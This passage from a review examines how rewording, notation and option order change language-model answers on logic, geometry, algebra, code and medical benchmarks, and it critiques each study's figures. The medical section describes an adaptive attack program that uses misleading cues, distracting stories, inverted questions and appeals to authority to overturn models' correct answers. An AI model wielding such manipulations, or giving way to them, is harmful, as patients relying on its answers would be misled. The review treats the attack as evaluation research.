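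Reinforcement learning worked better. The model answered each prompt four times, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. Across twelve unseen vocabularies, invariance rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. On front/behind, it rose to 73.3% in one run but reached only 67.3% in a second run of the same training. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is generally better at teaching a rule.

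Jiang and Zhai added a bonus for giving the same answer to every version of a problem, but it had no effect. Training compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and the bonus could never rank a wrong answer above a right one. The improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers.

After training, the model also gave the same answer to a repeated front/behind prompt 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%. Invariance rose less, so the gap between consistency on repeated prompts and invariance grew from 7.5 points to 20.4. Before training, random variation in the model's answers may have hidden much of its sensitivity to wording. On lines of 256 names or more, compared with at most 128 in its training problems, its answers to the two forms agreed less often than chance would predict.

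### Logic puzzles in disguise

Jiang and Zhai's rewrites are short and nearly as easy to read as the originals. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, set out to make questions harder to read while keeping their logic the same. Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions of four kinds. The table gives accuracy without worked examples in the prompt for GPT-5 and o4-mini, both reasoning models from 2025, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

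| Task | GPT-5 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 98% → 56% | 92% → 68% | 86% → 74% |
| Family relations, longer disguise | 52% → 45% | 69% → 41% | 57% → 27% |
| Number series | 77% → 60% | 60% → 57% | 24% → 4% |
| Directions | 64% → 44% | 62% → 45% | 29% → 14% |

Some of the restated problems take more steps to solve than the originals. In the directions task, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes six stretches, four of which cancel out. A model that handled each stretch correctly 95% of the time would solve about 90% of the two-stretch walks and 74% of the six-stretch ones, even if the new wording itself caused no errors. In the number series, planet names or long strings of letters and digits replace some of the numbers, so the solver has to decode them before looking for the pattern.

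GPT-5's fall from 98% to 56% in formal logic is the most striking result, and Borah and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on surface patterns. Their own examples cast doubt on this. They print one wrong answer by GPT-5 for each task, and in three of the four the rewrite seems to have changed the problem:

- **Formal logic.** In the original, any game that sells more than a million copies enters the top ten. The rewrite makes selling a million copies "a necessity" for being on the list. GPT-5 replied that a million sales would not be enough, which is what the new sentence implies, and lost the mark.
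- **Family relations.** The original boy is the son of the only son of the speaker's grandfather, so he is the speaker's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with "great-grandfather's only grandson", who is the speaker's father. The boy is now the speaker's son if the speaker is a man, or her nephew if she is a woman. GPT-5 answered "son", but the key still had "brother".
- **Directions.** Two men set off in opposite directions and meet after 3 km. The rewrite, as printed, leaves out "opposite". GPT-5 assumed they started in the same direction and answered 4 km.

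The fourth was a real mistake. GPT-5 decoded the series and found the missing number, 31, but answered with the next number in the series.

Four chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how many of the 1,108 questions have faults. Two undergraduates scored up to 99% on both versions, which suggests either that faults are rare or that people read faulty questions as the setters intended. The two annotators who checked the rewrites agreed closely (kappa above 0.88), but they evidently passed these three. An automated theorem prover also checked the formal logic. It can confirm that two formulas are equivalent, but not that an English sentence matches its formula.

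GPT-5's 42-point drop in formal logic is also odd because the older GPT-4o lost only 12 points. GPT-5 may have interpreted the rewrites more literally, so faulty ones lowered its score more. Until someone rechecks the questions, the fall to 56% is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 handles equivalent restatements.

Negation may still make models' answers inconsistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions, each changed by one known logical operation. For instance, "Is it true that cats are mammals?" becomes a question with two negatives that has the same answer. Changes that add several negatives caused most of the inconsistency, and ordinary rewording caused little. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 had a separate difficulty with quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some".

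When Jiang and Zhai reworded sentences in the ordering problems as negatives ("Amy is not behind Bob") instead of using the plain converse, Qwen3.5-27B's invariance fell from 75.2% to 60.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%. These puzzles differ from the ones that produced the 42-point fall, but their rewrites have a sound answer key, so GPT-5's 3-point fall is another reason to doubt the larger one.

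*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) changes the formal version of each problem and then translates the result back into English. It still reports substantial drops in accuracy for advanced models. This method preserves the logic better than editing English sentences directly, although the translation can introduce the same kind of error as in LogiQAte.

### Right in all four forms

On *InvariantBench*, a broader benchmark, models look much less robust when scored on consistency than on accuracy. Wasi, Khan and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,200 problems from 16 tasks, with each problem written in four equivalent forms. Accuracy fell by 1 to 5% for strong models and by more than 10 points for smaller ones. The best systems were fully consistent across the forms on over 48% of problems, most models on below 5%, and people on over 98%.

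The consistency figures look far worse than the drops in accuracy, but the two may be compatible. If full consistency means getting all four forms of a problem right, and failures on the forms are independent, a model with an 83% chance on each form would be fully consistent on 47% of problems (0.83⁴). A model with a 47% chance would be fully consistent on about 5%. These accuracies are ordinary for a hard test, so low consistency could arise without any special weakness on restated problems.

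*FormInv*, a protocol for testing mathematical reasoning, found that nine models were consistent across about six paraphrases on between 50% and 82% of theorems, and that most of the difference between models followed from their accuracy. After accounting for accuracy, the models were consistent on about 9 percentage points more of the theorems than they would be if failures were independent, because failures tended to fall on the same theorems. No model did best on every kind of paraphrase, so a benchmark's choice of paraphrases partly determines which model ranks first.

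### One triangle in three notations

Geometry has several notations that students learn separately. Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, took 158 problems from Indian school textbooks and tested 11 models on each in three forms. A triangle with an area of 30 shows the differences:

- **Euclidean.** Triangle *ABC* has a right angle at *A*, with *AB* = 5 and *AC* = 12. Find its area. The solver calculates ½ × 5 × 12 = 30.
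- **Coordinate.** *A* is (1, 2), *B* is (6, 2) and *C* is (1, 14). Find the area of triangle *ABC*. The solver can notice that *AB* is horizontal and *AC* vertical, subtract to get lengths of 5 and 12, and then do the same sum.
- **Vector.** *A*, *B* and *C* have position vectors (1, 1, 1), (4, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 13). Find the area of triangle *ABC*. Subtracting gives *AB* = (3, 4, 0) and *AC* = (0, 0, 12). Their cross product is (48, −36, 0), which has length √(2304 + 1296) = 60, and half of that is 30.

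The vector version takes more work to solve than the Euclidean one. The Euclidean version gives the right angle and both lengths, while the vector version requires six subtractions, a cross product and a square root. Jawandhia and colleagues make a similar count and suggest the longer calculation as one possible reason the models have difficulty with vectors. They controlled statistically for prompt length and symbol density, but not for the number of steps in the solution.

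The table gives results for five of the models. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the model first converted the problem to Euclidean form and then solved it.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All three right | Euclidean, after converting | Vector, after converting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40.1% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39.2% | 95% | 97% |
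| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 46.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 66.5% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4.4% | 23% | 16% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, scoring 14 points higher on Euclidean problems than on vector problems. It solved 25 problems in Euclidean but not vector form, and 4 in vector but not Euclidean form. Six of the 11 models showed a significant difference between these two forms on McNemar's test. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction of the published *p*-values, the difference remains significant for two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

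Conversion raised Gemini's vector accuracy by 52 points, and Jawandhia and colleagues conclude that the stronger models could already solve the problems but struggled with the notation. The Euclidean results cast doubt on that explanation, because Gemini improved by 37 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 34 on those problems, which needed no conversion. Something else in the two-stage procedure must have helped, perhaps the extra space for working through the problem. The narrower gap between forms afterwards is still consistent with a benefit from conversion, but both models scored near 95%, which left little room for a gap.

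The first experiment may also have understated what the models could do. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 solved only about half of these school problems and did worse than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

The consistency figures for the second experiment contradict each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 91.8% of the problems in all three forms, but supposedly gave the same answer in all three for only 74.1%. Three correct answers to the same problem must be equal, so the scoring presumably treated "3/2" and "1.5" as different.

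### Stories and equations

A story problem and its equation also differ in how much work they leave. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 85 algebra problems, each written as a story, an equation and an equation in words. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours in all. How far did he go? The equation is

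*x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6,

so *x* is 360/23, or about 15.7 miles. In words, it becomes a question about a number which, multiplied by the sum of 1/20 and 1/3, gives 6.

Whoever wrote the equation had already translated the story into algebra, which is the hard part for many students. They had also decided that *x* is the distance one way, although "how far did he go" could mean the whole trip of 31.3 miles. A model that gave the longer distance would be marked wrong on the story but could still solve the equation.

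The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama-3.3-70B. They either gave a final answer with no working or wrote a Python program that the researchers ran. Average accuracy across the models differed only modestly between the three forms. Writing code did not reliably narrow the gaps, and for Llama it widened them. It also added new ways to fail, and most of Gemini's failures came from breaking the rule that it output only code rather than from mathematical errors.

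Nath and colleagues also compared answering directly with using code for each form. The difference was significant for stories (χ² = 13.14, *p* = 0.0003) and equations (χ² = 8.44, *p* = 0.004), but not for equations in words (*p* = 0.105). The effects were small, with Cramér's *V* of at most 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests measure the effect of using code within each form, so they can't show whether one form is harder than another.

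The *p*-values are probably too small as well. *V* is the square root of χ²/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers, so the reported values imply about 2,500 answers for each form. But 85 problems, five models and two methods give only 850 combinations, so the tests apparently counted each one about three times. The models ran with the randomness setting at zero, so repeated answers would usually be the same. If they were all identical, χ² for stories would fall to about 4.4, which would not pass the study's corrected threshold.

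### Restated programming tasks

Programming tasks are easier to score than most because a tester can run the model's code, but it is hard to be sure that two requests are equivalent. For example, one might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and another for a function that returns the number that no other number in the list exceeds. Both describe the same result for every non-empty list, but neither covers an empty one. If the hidden tests include an empty list, the model has to guess what the tester wants, and the wording may affect its guess.

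A rewrite also has to keep any names that the tests rely on. Llama-3.3-70B's sharp drop on HumanEval, described earlier, came partly from prompts with damaged function names, so it is weak evidence of how well models handle a reworded request.

Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) designed a closer test of restatement. They gave code generators prompts that kept the same meaning while the syntax moved gradually further from the original. According to the paper, earlier work on the robustness of code generators had not examined this growing distance. They also developed attacks that search for equivalent prompts on which a generator fails. The gradually changing prompts are more useful than the attacks for judging ordinary restatement, because they can show how performance changes with distance.

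In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues edit programs instead of rewording requests. They apply a random series of edits to pairs of programs and ask a model whether the two programs in each pair still do the same thing. This skill matters for translating or tidying up code, but a model could be bad at it and still write a correct program from either of two wordings of a request. To measure that directly, a tester would have to run the same hidden tests on programs written from each wording, repeating each prompt to allow for noise.

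## Medical questions and other professional tasks

Testers can check a restated program by running it, but they usually need a clinician to check a restated clinical question. As described earlier, the clinicians who reviewed edited exam questions often disagreed about whether the questions were still valid. Even so, researchers have tested altered questions more in medicine than in any other regulated field. Many of their best-known results come from changing a question's content as well as its form, so a drop in accuracy means little unless the reader knows what the researchers changed.

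### Questions that come with an image

One of the broadest studies tested models on medical questions that include an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Eric Topol (2026) announced its publication, writing that the models were "not ready" and mentioning faulty reasoning, shortcuts and hallucinations.

The main tests used 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table gives the preprint's accuracy figures for four models from 2025 before and after each change. All rows except the first two and the last use a smaller set of NEJM questions, which the researchers selected because their answers depend on the image.

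| Change | Equivalent? | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, *JAMA* | No | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.5% → 78.4% |
| Image removed, NEJM | No | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 75.9% → 66.5% |
| Image removed, image needed | No | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% | 61.7% → 37.7% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| Options reordered, with image | Yes | 66.3% → 70.9% | 67.4% → 70.3% | 61.7% → 64.0% | 58.9% → 55.4% |
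| Options reordered, no image | Order only | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% | 37.7% → 31.4% | 33.7% → 33.7% |
| Four wrong options replaced, with image | No | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% | 61.7% → 89.1% | 58.9% → 85.1% |
| Four wrong options replaced, no image | No | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% | 37.7% → 20.0% | 33.7% → 17.1% |
| Image swapped for one that fits another option | No | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% | 76.7% → 52.5% | 71.7% → 37.5% |

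Reordering the options while keeping the image is the only change here that leaves the question equivalent, and it did little harm to accuracy. Three of the models improved slightly. The percentages imply a set of 175 questions, so GPT-5 had a net gain of 8 correct answers and o4-mini a net loss of 6. Changes of that size could easily be chance. More individual answers may have changed, since gains and losses cancel out in these totals.

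The study's evidence that option order matters comes from the runs without the image, in which GPT-5 lost 10 correct answers. Without the image, a model has to rely on clues in the text or on memory, and a remembered answer may depend on its original position in the list. The result is a useful warning about the benchmark, but it does not show that a doctor who supplies the image would get a different answer if the options were reordered.

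The other tests check whether models rely on shortcuts. Without the image, the four models still answered 34% to 38% of the image-dependent questions correctly, whereas guessing among the five options would give 20%. Some of this may be legitimate inference, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely than others. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored only 3.4% because it often refused to choose without the image, which is arguably the best response.

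Replacing all four wrong options lowered the models' accuracy without the image to about chance, which the study treats as a sign that they rely on superficial patterns in the wording. But it also raised their accuracy with the image to between 85% and 93%. The new options were probably easy to rule out with the image and hard to tell apart without it. If so, the result is good evidence that the models use the images.

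When the image was swapped, which changed the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points. This suggests that they had partly learned to associate a question with its published answer. However, the text of each question stayed the same, so a case history may still have pointed to the original diagnosis, and a doctor might also hesitate when a patient's history and scan disagree.

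The study combines five of its tests into one robustness score, the average of 1 − *f*, where *f* is a model's fragility on each test. One test counts a model as fragile if it loses accuracy without the image, and another if it scores above chance without the image. A model that ignored images would get a perfect mark on the first and could do very badly on the second. The average is therefore hard to interpret, and it does not measure robustness to restatement.

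### Shuffled options and written reasoning

Smaller models seem to depend much more on the order of the options. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams. When they reordered the options, the model changed its answer on an average of 59.1% of the questions. They ran the model with the randomness setting at zero, so random variation cannot explain this. Moving every option along by one or two places lowered accuracy the most, by up to 27.4 points. In one example, the model answered B before and after the shuffle, although B had become a different option.

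The largest drop should be treated with caution. The model's accuracy with direct answers was 47.6%, so a fall of 27.4 points would leave it at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that always kept its original letter would score about 17% after such a move, so a strong tendency to keep the same letter could produce this result, but so could a scoring program that matched the letters to the wrong options. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, the model averaged 45.1% across four orderings, which is difficult to reconcile with such a strong tendency. The same doubt applies to the halving of GPT-4o-mini's accuracy after a shuffle, described earlier.

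A majority vote over the four orderings raised accuracy from 45.1% to 49.0%. Reading the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, instead of waiting for it to write an answer, worked even better. It gave an accuracy of 51.8% and almost removed the preference for particular letters. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured that preference as

bias = ¼ Σ |*P*(model picks letter *i*) − *P*(letter *i* is correct)|,

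where the sum covers the four letters. It fell from 0.137 to 0.013. So the model had some knowledge that its written answers did not show.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%. With the reasoning, the model got 750 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it, and 512 right that it had missed, a difference too large to be chance. This prompt changes how the model has to answer rather than the question itself. Part of the drop may come from the test's limit of 256 tokens per response, since a response cut off before the answer would be marked wrong. Step-by-step prompts also lowered accuracy in the image study, on two benchmarks and for every model except o4-mini.

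### Hidden and replaced options

Patients do not normally give a chatbot a list of diagnoses to choose from. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such options help GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The model answered the diagnosis questions from two exam benchmarks, 949 from MedQA and 921 from the harder MedXpertQA, each with and without its options.

| Benchmark | Options shown | Options hidden | Right only with options | Right only without options |
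|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 82.1% | 59.9% | about 25% | about 3% |
| MedXpertQA | 23.2% | 19.3% | about 14% | about 10% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies and the share of questions whose result changed (28.3% for MedQA and 24.1% for MedXpertQA). Hiding the options lowered accuracy by 22.2 points on MedQA but only 3.9 on MedXpertQA. The drop on MedXpertQA was smaller because gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others. The model got nearly a quarter of the MedXpertQA questions right in only one of the two formats.

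Hiding the answer options keeps the facts of the case but makes the task harder. If the model guessed at random among four options on every question it could not otherwise answer, its MedQA accuracy would rise from 59.9% to about 70%. Its accuracy with the options shown was 82.1%, so they must have helped in other ways, for example by letting the model recognise a diagnosis it would not have thought of.

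Scoring also accounts for some of the difference. Another language model judged the free-text answers, and two clinicians who reviewed a sample of this kind of matching found that it tended to reject answers that were borderline equivalent to the correct diagnosis. So the 22.2-point drop is a poor measure of sensitivity to form, but it is better evidence that a multiple-choice score overstates how well the model would do for someone who has no list of diagnoses.

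A study in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025 kept the multiple-choice format of MedQA questions but replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 questions, which were used in the test. Accuracy fell for all six models tested, by about 9 percentage points (6 questions) for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 points (26 questions) for Llama-3.3-70B.

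As noted earlier, rejecting every listed answer is a different task from choosing one. It is especially awkward in medicine, where the second-best treatment is often still reasonable, and a doctor who picked it might be showing sound judgement about what to do when the ideal drug is unavailable. The gap between the two models is still informative, because both faced this difficulty and one performed much better.

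### Familiar cases with a changed fact

In a July 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers from the Mount Sinai health system and their colleagues changed a deciding fact in well-known puzzles, some of them from medical ethics, as in the earlier example of the feathers and the bricks. In the original version of one puzzle, a boy is hurt in a car crash with his father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When the researchers changed the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

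In a second case, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had agreed to the transfusion, some models still advised overriding their refusal.

The right answer changes, so these are not equivalent restatements. They show that a familiar story can override a plainly stated fact, but not how often this happens in practice, because they are based on famous puzzles that models are especially likely to have memorised.

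A diagnostic case described by HLTH (2026), a health-technology conference organiser, has a similar trap. A patient has a cough and takes enalapril, a blood pressure drug well known for causing coughs, but the cough began before the first pill. Dr Farag tested models on this case in September 2025 and was disappointed by their answers. He repeated the prompt in March 2026 with 13 models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and HLTH describes those results even more negatively. Repeating the test on newer models is useful, but one case is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

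### The way patients write

Exam questions describe patients in the third person and in medical language. Li and colleagues rewrote their questions in the first person and, in a separate test, added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety. Of all the changes in their study, these two are the closest to ordinary restatement.

GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on MedQA barely changed, falling from 59.9% to 59.6% with questions in the first person and to 58.7% with the anxious sentence. On MedXpertQA, each change lowered it from 19.3% to 18.8%. But on 13% to 15% of questions, the changes turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, since the model ran with a fairly high randomness setting. Li and colleagues ran every test five times, so the share due to randomness could be estimated from their data.

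They then chose 2,697 real questions that patients had sent to doctors through an online service called HealthCareMagic, and had a language model rewrite each one as a neutral third-person case description with a single question about the diagnosis. The rewrites were supposed to keep all the clinical content. Five models answered both versions: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which was also used in the exam tests.

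Real messages rarely have a single correct diagnosis, so the study scores a model's whole list of suggestions. Plausibility is the share of the suggested diagnoses that appear in a reference list of plausible ones. Coverage is the share of a shorter reference list that the model mentions. The study uses two of these shorter lists, one of the most likely conditions and one of dangerous conditions that a doctor should rule out.

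Suppose a model suggests six conditions in reply to a patient's own words. Five are plausible, and the six include both dangerous conditions on the reference list, so plausibility is 83% and coverage of dangerous conditions is 100%. If the model suggests three conditions in reply to the neutral version, all plausible but including only one of the dangerous ones, plausibility rises to 100% and coverage falls to 50%.

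With the neutral wording, all five models gave shorter and more plausible lists of conditions but missed more of the likely and dangerous ones. They also expressed uncertainty less often and made more claims about the patient that the message did not support. Li and colleagues do not call either version better. The neutral wording brought the models' replies closer to the doctors' short, focused ones than the patients' own wording did.

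Part of the effect may come from a change in the request. Many patients ask several things at once, such as what is wrong, what to take and whether to worry, while in every neutral version the only request is for a diagnosis. The rewriting also removed the patient's guess at the diagnosis and any details that the rewriting model classed as clinically irrelevant, but removing only these had little effect. Changing the structure of the request or its tone had a larger effect, and changing both had a larger one still.

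The reference lists are also imperfect. Three language models compiled them by majority vote, and two clinicians checked the lists for a sample of 50 messages. For 10 of the 50, both clinicians independently thought the list of dangerous conditions was incomplete. Errors in the lists affect the absolute scores more than the comparison, because both versions of a message are scored against the same lists.

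### A program that searches for failures

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) reports that about 94% of answers that had been correct became wrong under an automated attack, the highest failure rate in this field. This figure does not measure sensitivity to wording.

They began by asking 16 models MedQA questions in the usual way, and the median accuracy was 86%. They then told the models that more than one option could be correct, which lowered the median to 80% and cost three of the models more than 35 points. They kept this instruction for the rest of the test. For each model, they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and gave them to an attacking program, itself built on language models. The program had up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer, and in each round it read the model's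 previous replies and chose among six kinds of change:

- negating an answer option
- inverting the question, for example by asking which treatment is *not* suitable
- adding more wrong options
- adding a distracting story
- adding a cue that tempts the model towards a wrong answer
- inserting a physiologically impossible detail

Adding a distracting story is the only change that could leave the problem equivalent, provided nothing in the story is relevant to the case. Inverting the question was the most effective change, with an average success rate of 60%, but it reverses what the model has to find.

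Repeated attempts also raise the share of correct answers overturned. If each of five attempts independently overturned 43% of the correct answers, together they would overturn 94% (1 − 0.57⁵). The actual attempts were not independent, because the program adapted to each reply, which should make it more effective. The result is therefore close to the worst case for each question. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 69% of its correct answers overturned, while the average for open models was 98%.

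The attack also worked on open-ended questions. Pan and colleagues used 192 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores replies against criteria written by doctors, and tried to make a model break a criterion it had originally met. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. This shows that misleading inputs can make models fail, but not how a model responds when the same case is reworded.

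A separate part of the study, which addresses that question more directly, used 415 scenarios, each with a clinical note, the patient's own account and a request such as an assessment of urgency. Rewriting the patient's account in another dialect, register or language produced a biased answer in 23.9% of cases on average, and adding emotion produced one in 24.1%. Adding one sentence that appealed to authority, recent experience or a similar influence produced one in 81.1%.

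The two lower rates are still not estimates for ordinary patients. For each scenario, the program picked the dialect or emotion it rated most likely to change the answer, and the options included extreme rudeness and obscure slang. Some answers would also have changed if the same question had been asked again or given a harmless edit. In the test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the 24% may be unrelated to dialect or emotion.

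Unrealistic tests are common in this field. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 medical robustness studies published up to September 2025. They judged that 11 used only situations that could plausibly arise in clinical work, 19 used none and 3 were mixed. In 15 of the 19, the main problem was a deliberate attempt to deceive the model. An earlier version of the study by Pan and colleagues was in that group.

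A plausible test can still change the content of a question rather than restate it. Several of the 11 studies, for example, gave models misleading information, as a mistaken patient might. The review counts a direct swap of a patient's sex as implausible because no clinician would ask for one, but such a swap can be a good test for bias. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a rewrite is realistic and whether it is equivalent to the original.

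### Whether the results still apply

People often object that the models in these studies were out of date by the time the results appeared. GPT-5 was ten months old when the image study came out in *Nature Medicine*. Pan and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, tested models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They note that models now change within weeks, and give this as a reason to generate new test questions for every run, so that developers cannot train on a fixed set.

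The reply is partly convincing. Shuffling affected small models most, and stronger models were less affected by the replaced option and the automated attack. Newer systems also do extremely well on exams in their standard form. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing questions correctly, citing another paper in *Nature Medicine*.

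However, a model can score high on the published wording and still have these weaknesses. GPT-5 was among the best models in the image study but lost nearly 32 points when the image changed. The enalapril case suggests that some models of early 2026 can still be misled by a familiar pattern, but nobody appears to have repeated the larger tests on them. The simplest and most useful repeat would have the strongest current models answer clinician-approved paraphrases of the same questions several times each.

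### Law and finance

There is little evidence from law and finance. Lawyers and accountants often restate information, but it is hard to find published tests that change the form of a statute, a contract or a set of accounts without changing its content. There is no good basis yet for estimating how often such a change would alter a model's answer.

Legal text is especially difficult to restate because a paraphrase that seems harmless to an ordinary reader may not be equivalent to a lawyer. For example, a rule might say that a tenant who gives less than 30 days' notice must pay a fee unless the landlord waives it. An equivalent version might say that a departing tenant owes the fee unless they gave at least 30 days' notice or the landlord waived it. A model should reach the same result from both versions for a tenant who gave 20 days' notice and got no waiver. But changing "must" to "should"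 could turn a duty into a recommendation, and courts sometimes treat a drafter's choice of words as evidence of what a rule means.

Accounts should be easier to test than medical questions. A loss of $2.5 million can appear as (2,500) in a table headed "$ thousands", as −2,500,000 in a spreadsheet or as a phrase in a report. A program could produce all three from the same ledger and calculate the correct answer to a question about profit margins. This would avoid most of the disagreements that complicate the medical tests, though it would leave out the judgements accountants make, such as whether to count a doubtful debt as a loss.

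## Why the form of a problem changes the answer, and what a failure shows

A model might read a loss of $2.5 million correctly in a sentence and get it wrong when it appears as (2,500) in a table. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised questions worded like the sentence, misread the brackets, or applied the wrong procedure to the table. Researchers have looked for evidence of several such causes, mostly in small open models, but the evidence is often weaker than their conclusions suggest.

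### Memorised test questions

If a model saw a benchmark question and its answer in training, the exact wording is a strong cue to the answer. A paraphrase weakens that cue, so this contamination could produce the kind of drop in accuracy that restatement tests find.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for this link in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and flagged 13.8% as contaminated because the search results contained both the correct answer and much of the wording. They then took 100 other questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, a paraphrase and a version that described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 61.5% accuracy on the original questions, 56.4% on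 the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

The largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, and Reddy and Karmakar argue that these match the subjects' high contamination. But the high contamination rates they cite are for neighbouring subjects, such as accounting and philosophy, and they had not searched for any of the questions that were reworded. With about 17 questions per subject, a few awkward rewrites could also change the pattern. The two results tables give different average drops for the indirect versions (7.0 and 11.5 points). GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases than on the originals.

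In another test, the models had to fill in a hidden word from a question or a hidden wrong option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Much of that could be guesswork, since readers can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Reproducing a wrong option word for word is better evidence of memorisation, and five of the six models did so for 13% to 21% of questions. Some of those options are guessable too. For example, if the other three are "1 only", "2 only" and "both 1 and 2", the fourth is probably "neither".

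Contamination cannot be the only cause of sensitivity to form. GPT-5 could not have memorised Jiang and Zhai's newly generated ordering problems, yet rewording them still lowered its accuracy. A researcher could measure how much contamination adds on public benchmarks by writing new questions of matched difficulty after a model's training ended, paraphrasing the old and new questions in the same way, and comparing the drops in accuracy.

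### Unfamiliar sentences

A model may also use the grammar of a question as a clue to which method to use. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue that models often fail because unfamiliar phrasing leads them to a familiar but wrong procedure. They tested five small open models, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, on four sets of school word problems.

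They first gave each question a complexity score based on a theory of how people process sentences. On GSM8K, the questions that a model got wrong had higher average scores than those it got right, and this was true of all five models. However, the score is mostly a measure of length. It is

score = integration cost / *N* + peak storage cost / number of words + *N*,

where *N* is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs. The integration cost counts such words that come between grammatically linked words, and the storage cost counts the links a reader is still waiting to complete. In "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", *N* is 5 and the first term is only 0.2. Williamson and colleagues call the score independent of length, but adding a plain sentence to a question raises *N* even if the grammar stays simple. Longer word problems also tend to need more steps, which could explain the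 result without any effect of grammar.

Their second experiment is more direct. For each question a model got wrong, they found a grammatically similar question it had got right, then had a Llama model rewrite the failed question in the style of the one it got right. On GSM8K this raised accuracy by 4.3 to 11.7 points, so the models now solved 13% to 32% of the questions they had failed.

These gains could not have been negative, because Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the failed questions. In the invented test of 100 problems used earlier, the restatement lowered accuracy by 2 points overall, but it would still have "rescued" 13 of the 30 original failures. The study lacks a comparison with other rewrites, for example in the style of a randomly chosen question, applied both to questions the model got right and to those it got wrong. The rewriting model may also have contributed to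 the gains. Llama solved 75% of the original GSM8K questions and Granite only 24%, so Granite may have benefited from a stronger model's reading of the question. One annotator checked only 10 rewrites, all of which had led to a right answer.

So rewording can rescue many failed questions, but it isn't clear that familiar grammar is the reason.

### Tokens and favoured answers

Restating a problem nearly always changes its tokens. An unusual name may be split into several tokens, while a common one is a single token, and "$5" may appear far more often than "5 dollars" in a model's training data.

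There is little direct evidence of how much tokenization matters. The closest is the padding test by Romanou and colleagues, in which padding lowered the performance of Llama-3.1-8B far more than that of Claude Opus 4.5. Padding changes the tokens without changing the words, but it also makes the prompt look unusual. A cleaner test would keep the characters identical and change only how they are split into tokens.

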